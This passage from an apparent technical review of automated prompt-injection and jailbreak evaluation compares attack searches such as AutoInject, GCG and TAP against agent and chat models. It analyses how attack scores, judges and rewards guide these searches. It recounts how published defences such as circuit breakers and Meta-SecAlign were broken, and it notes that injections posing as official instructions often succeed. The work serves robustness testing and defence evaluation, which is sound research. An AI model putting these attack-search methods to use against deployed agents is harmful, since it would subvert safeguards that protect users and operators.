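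AutoInject succeeded on 42.5% of tasks against Qwen3-4B and 35.0% against Gemma-3-4B, compared with 23.0% and 20.2% for GCG. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to GCG's objective, which rewards compliance instead of a correct tool call. However, they took the GCG figures from a thesis by Hofer and colleagues without rerunning the attack, and the two methods search very differently. An evolutionary search that also scored attempts by their success and a critic model's ratings reached 40.0% and 35.0%, so AutoInject had little or no advantage over it on these small models.

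The effect of the comparison is clearer from an experiment on 144 banking tasks in which Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method:

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| No comparison | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| No training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

The comparison added less than 3 points on GPT-4.1-nano, where attacks often succeeded without it, and almost 12 on GPT-5-nano. This fits the argument that partial credit matters most when success is rare. When the attacker wasn't trained, the comparison made little difference on either model, so it was mainly useful as a training signal.

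A good score was not enough by itself, though. Chen and colleagues gave the same three-part reward to a search that randomly changed 30% of the best suffix at each step. On the full set of 949 tasks, this search succeeded 34.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the trained attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time. Since both used the same reward, the 24-point gap is another reason not to attribute TAP's lead on Gemini 2.0 to its score alone.

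AutoInject also succeeded on 21.9% of 32 difficult tasks against Meta-SecAlign-70B. This is not comparable with *Claudini*'s 100% against the same model, because *Claudini*'s attack only had to make the model output the word "Hacked".

### Judge errors and misleading rewards

A judge's mistakes matter more as the number of samples grows. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 50 harmless answers is 39%. A search that generates thousands of answers and keeps every one the judge accepts will tend to collect the judge's errors. Beyer and colleagues used a judge designed to avoid false positives, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

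The risk is greater when the same judge guides the search and grades the result. In their GCG tests, Geisler and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier that Zhu and colleagues had found too lenient for both. Some of the gain on Llama 3, from 35% to 73%, could therefore come from exploiting the classifier's mistakes. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the PGD tests used a different HarmBench classifier as the reward and results still improved on all five models. However, both classifiers come from the same project and may share some faults.

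Near-binary verdicts also bring back the original problem of giving the search little guidance. The HarmBench judges gave almost every answer a reward close to 0 or 1, so Geisler and colleagues also judged the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of an answer. Their search could then concentrate on a harmful beginning even if the answer later stopped being harmful. This is less useful for tool calls, because an incomplete call does nothing.

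Partial credit can also reward failed attacks. AutoInject's comparison model is given only the two suffixes and the task, not what the target did, so a suffix can be rewarded for looking persuasive to a different model. Early in training, when γ is 0.8, a failed attack that leaves the user's task intact and wins the comparison outright receives a reward of 1.1, while a successful attack that disrupts the user's task and loses the comparison receives 0.7. A successful attack is certain to receive more than a failed one only once γ falls below 0.4, which happens after 30% of the trials.

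Edit distance has a similar weakness if the tester applies it to the agent's text. An agent that warns the user by quoting the malicious call in its summary of the email may write something very close to the target string without calling anything. This would not count as a success, but a search that ranks failures by edit distance alone could still keep the injection that produced it.

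## How to check a score, and what a failed search shows

An evaluator can check any of these scores, from log-probability to edit distance, by measuring how often a sample of candidate texts from a search succeeds on held-out prompts and comparing each text's success rate with its score. The sample should include texts that the search rejected, to show whether any of them work better than the ones it kept. Testing sixty texts 100 times each takes 6,000 answers, which is feasible for anyone who can run a search over 256,000 candidates. If nearly every trial fails, the evaluator can first check the score on a less resistant model, or apply the estimators for rare outputs to a few texts.

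### A good correlation can hide a bad choice

Suppose an evaluator measures the success rates of ten planted texts and lists them in order of score:

| Text | Sum score of the tool call | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.8 | 22% |
| B | −2.1 | 61% |
| C | −2.3 | 35% |
| D | −2.6 | 18% |
| E | −2.9 | 48% |
| F | −6.0 | 4% |
| G | −9.0 | 1% |
| H | −12.0 | 2% |
| I | −16.0 | 0.2% |
| J | −21.0 | 0.05% |

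Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (k × (k² − 1))

k is the number of texts, and d is the difference between a text's rank by score and its rank by success rate. For all ten texts, Σd² is 22 and ρ is 0.87, so the score looks good, but for the five best-scoring texts, Σd² is 20 and ρ is exactly zero.

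A search would keep text A, which succeeds 22% of the time. A random pick from all ten texts would succeed 19% of the time on average, and a random pick from the five highest-scoring texts would succeed 37% of the time. The score is therefore useful for ruling out the bottom half. An evaluator who ran 50 trials on each of the top five and kept the text that succeeded most often would choose text B about nine times in ten.

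Any imperfect score will correlate less well with success among texts with similar scores, and the top five here are within 1.1 of each other. Five texts are also too few to show whether score and success are related, since unrelated ones would still give a rank correlation of 0.7 or more over a tenth of the time. The evaluator therefore needs dozens of texts with scores near the top. For GCG, these should include one-token variants of the same suffix.

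The evaluator should also calculate the correlation separately within each run. If one task is easier than another, it may have both better scores and more successes. This produces a strong correlation across runs even if the score doesn't predict which of two texts for the same task will work better. The correlation of 0.90 that Ben-Tov and Sharif found uses averages for whole search methods, so it also doesn't show how well the loss predicts which of two suffixes in one run will work better.

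### Predicted and observed success

Grouping texts by score shows how far the score is from the success rate. Hofer (2025), in *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents*, a master's thesis, did this for GCG attacks on agents. The target string was a sentence in which the agent says that it will do what the attacker wants, and an attack succeeded only if the agent then did it. The loss was a sum, so it converts directly into the probability of the target sentence:

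| Final loss | Probability of the target sentence | Number of injections | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 37% to 100% | 9 | 44.4% |
| 1 to 2 | 14% to 37% | 52 | 40.4% |
| 2 to 3 | 5% to 14% | 74 | 28.4% |
| 3 to 4 | 2% to 5% | 51 | 27.5% |
| Above 4 | Below 2% | 630 | 17.1% |

The loss ranks the groups correctly but is badly calibrated. From the first group to the last, the probability of the target falls at least twentyfold, while the share of successes falls by a factor of 2.6. One injection with a final loss of 27.0, a probability of about two in a trillion, succeeded in every trial. Every injection stated the attacker's goal in plain words, and Hofer suggests that this can be enough for success even when the optimised tokens around it have little effect.

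The first group in the table has only nine injections, so its true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. An injection also appears to count as a success if it worked at least once in several trials, because the successes implied by the shares add up to exactly the 168 injections that the thesis puts in that category. If so, the success rates for a single trial would be lower. The table pools many tasks, so some of the trend may come from easy tasks having lower losses.

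### Positions and decoding settings

When a score fails these checks, the log-probabilities at each position can help explain why. The evaluator should compare texts that succeed with texts that fail, instead of looking only at failures, as Liao and Sun did. If the two groups differ mainly at the marker that starts a tool call, the score should give that marker more weight. If a quotation mark accounts for much of the loss in texts that succeed, the target has the wrong format. Counting how many successful outputs contain the target string can also help.

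The evaluator should then repeat the comparison with the temperature (which controls how random sampling is), cut-offs and number of attempts that the deployed system will use. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, whether Gemma 3 1B or Llama 3.1 8B looked more resistant to GCG depended only on the number of attempts. A further test sampled 1,000 answers per request from Llama 3.1 8B without any adversarial text. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer peaked near a temperature of 1.0 and dropped sharply above it, as the answers became incoherent.

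### A high loss can still guide a search

Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, used the usual loss on an affirmative opening, but their search is very different from GCG. An attacker model writes 16 prompts from a set of instructions, and the search computes the loss for each. A second model reads some of the prompts in order of loss and describes what the better ones have in common. A third model revises the instructions using that description, and the process repeats for up to 15 rounds. The search keeps the sets of instructions whose best prompts have the lowest losses.

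They tested it on 50 requests from HarmBench and checked every apparent jailbreak by hand. Against a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, the defence that disrupts the model's internal activity, the method succeeded on 44% of requests and GCG on 2%. The loss stayed far higher than on the undefended model, and the successful answers didn't begin with the target string. In some, the model began with a refusal and then complied.

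Even so, successful attempts started and ended with lower losses, on average, than failed ones. This is weaker evidence for the score than it seems, because a difference that exists before the search has changed anything probably means that some requests were easier than others.

Another experiment, by Sabbaghi and colleagues, gives better evidence. They reversed the order in which the second model saw the prompts, so that it treated the worst as the best, and the success rate fell. The reversal changed only the information that came from the loss, so the loss must have been helping. Evaluators could test other scores the same way, by reversing or shuffling them and checking whether the search gets worse.

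The same kind of loss guided both searches, so a poor score can't fully explain GCG's 2% success rate. Much of the difference probably comes from the other search having a model write the prompts. PAIR and a version of TAP also do this but don't use the loss, and they succeeded on 22% and 32% of requests. The other search beat that version of TAP by only six requests.

### Was the score or the search to blame?

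*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with TAP on agents that handle email, banking, travel and team messages. Each of the 80 test cases paired a user's task with an attacker's goal. The experiment ran each search four times per case and tried each resulting text six times. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal. GCG optimised 30 tokens around the stated goal for 800 steps. In TAP, GPT-5 wrote the injections and GPT-5-mini rated the agent's responses from 1 to 10.

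On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 44.6% of trials and GCG in 23.0%. When each search had to find one text for many tasks, the rates were 45.2% and 24.1%. A single-task run took about 0.6 hours with TAP, compared with 1.5 with GCG. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's unstable optimisation.

Several results support this explanation. According to the thesis, when GCG was run on Qwen3-4B from different starting points for the same task, its final loss had an average standard deviation of 7.5, which corresponds to a factor of about 1,800 in the target's probability. The loss was still falling slowly when the runs ended. More than three quarters of the injections in the table above finished with a loss over 4, so the search had usually failed to make the target likely.

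Hofer and colleagues also replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random token changes. On two of the four groups of tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ordinary version, so the gradients did not visibly help. But both versions used the loss to choose among the proposed changes, so this experiment does not test the loss itself.

The score was also part of the problem. Only 40.4% of injections with a loss between 1 and 2 succeeded at least once, whereas TAP succeeded in 44.6% of single trials. GCG would therefore probably have trailed TAP even if every run had reached that range. GCG's results also depended on the target. On a smaller set of tasks, it succeeded about 13% of the time when the target was the agent's sentence of agreement and about 5% when it was the exact tool call.

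TAP's score was not well calibrated either. On Qwen3-4B, its judge rated every attack that worked as successful, but only 52.3% of the attacks it rated as successful actually worked. TAP often needed little searching, because an injection that posed as an official instruction frequently worked at the first attempt. Its lead is therefore better evidence of GPT-5's ability to write injections than of the quality of the rating. For GCG, the search was the bigger problem in most runs, but the score limited how much a better search could have gained.

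An evaluator can tell whether the score or the search caused a failure by scoring a text that already works, such as one written by a human tester. The score is the problem if it ranks this text below texts that fail, and the search is the problem if the score ranks the text above everything the search found. One such test would be to compute GCG's loss for TAP's successful injections.

### How a weak search makes a defence look strong

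Suppose a developer trains a model to resist attacks, and GCG's success rate falls from 60% to 2%. The drop alone doesn't show whether the training removed the weakness. The training may instead have made the one affirmative opening that GCG targets so unlikely that the loss no longer guides the search, while other attacks could still elicit harmful answers that begin differently.

This problem first became clear with image classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes gradient masking, in which the gradient doesn't point towards nearby inputs that would fool the model. For example, a classifier's output probabilities can be so extreme that the loss and its gradient round to zero. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated defensive distillation, a defence with this property, by computing the loss from the classifier's raw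 scores instead of its probabilities. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on gradients that misled attacks.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists signs that gradients are sound. Gradient-based attacks should beat gradient-free ones, more steps should make attacks succeed more often, and an attack with no limit on how much it changes the input should always succeed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that such a checklist doesn't catch every case. The comparison with gradient-free attacks is also hard to apply to language models, since random changes worked as well as gradients against Qwen3-4B, which had no special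 defence.

The test with unlimited changes carries over better. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, applied it to the circuit-breaker defence. The defence's creators had reported that an attack that freely adjusts the numerical vectors representing the input succeeded only 15.7% and 9.6% of the time on two models, which Schwinn and Geisler considered suspiciously low. They raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7% by changing the optimiser and the starting text, and to 100% on both models by also generating an answer every five steps, for up to 20 answers per request.

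The original attack started from a row of x's. Schwinn and Geisler found that the models could produce the target string correctly and then continue with more x's. The search had reached its target without getting a harmful answer, and the failure counted in the defence's favour. (An attacker can adjust these vectors only with direct access to the model, so the 100% doesn't describe the risk from ordinary users.)

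Nasr and colleagues found that language-model defences in general were weakly evaluated. They attacked 12 published defences, choosing and tuning an attack for each. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, though the majority had originally reported rates near zero. On a benchmark of agents, the success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attack texts to 96% with a search. A reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against circuit breakers.

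These results don't show that bad scores caused the original underestimates. Many of the original tests used fixed texts or a standard search with little computation, and the new attacks changed the texts, the scores and the budget all at once. Better automated searches also missed weaknesses. On a selected set of cases, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a competition with more than 500 people collectively broke every case.

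Published results for the same attack can vary widely. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collected published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B, which were 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. A report that GCG failed therefore means little unless it gives the settings and includes a control. The simplest control is to run the same search, with the same budget, on the model without its defence. If the search fails there too, its failure on the defended model is no evidence that the defence works.

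### What zero successes in 500 trials can show

Suppose the search ends, and its best text fails in all 500 test conversations. If the text's true success rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − r)⁵⁰⁰. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

With 95% confidence, the text therefore succeeds less than about 0.6% of the time. When no trial succeeds, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. If the rate were 0.6%, an attacker who sent the text to 1,000 similar users could expect about six successes. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a success.

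The limit applies to the average over conversations like those in the test. A text could still work every time in a rare kind of conversation that the 500 didn't include. The trials must also be independent. Under greedy decoding, repeating one conversation 500 times should give the same answer each time, so it shows no more than a single trial.

More importantly, the 0.6% applies to only one text. It puts no limit on the success rates of texts that the search never proposed or that it rejected because of a bad score. In the invented table, a search that kept text D would have missed a text that works more than three times as often, and no number of trials on D would have revealed it. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

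An evaluator can repeat the search to estimate how likely it is to succeed. If 20 independent runs with different starting points all fail to produce a working text, another run has a less than 14% chance of producing one, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the same search with the same score and budget.
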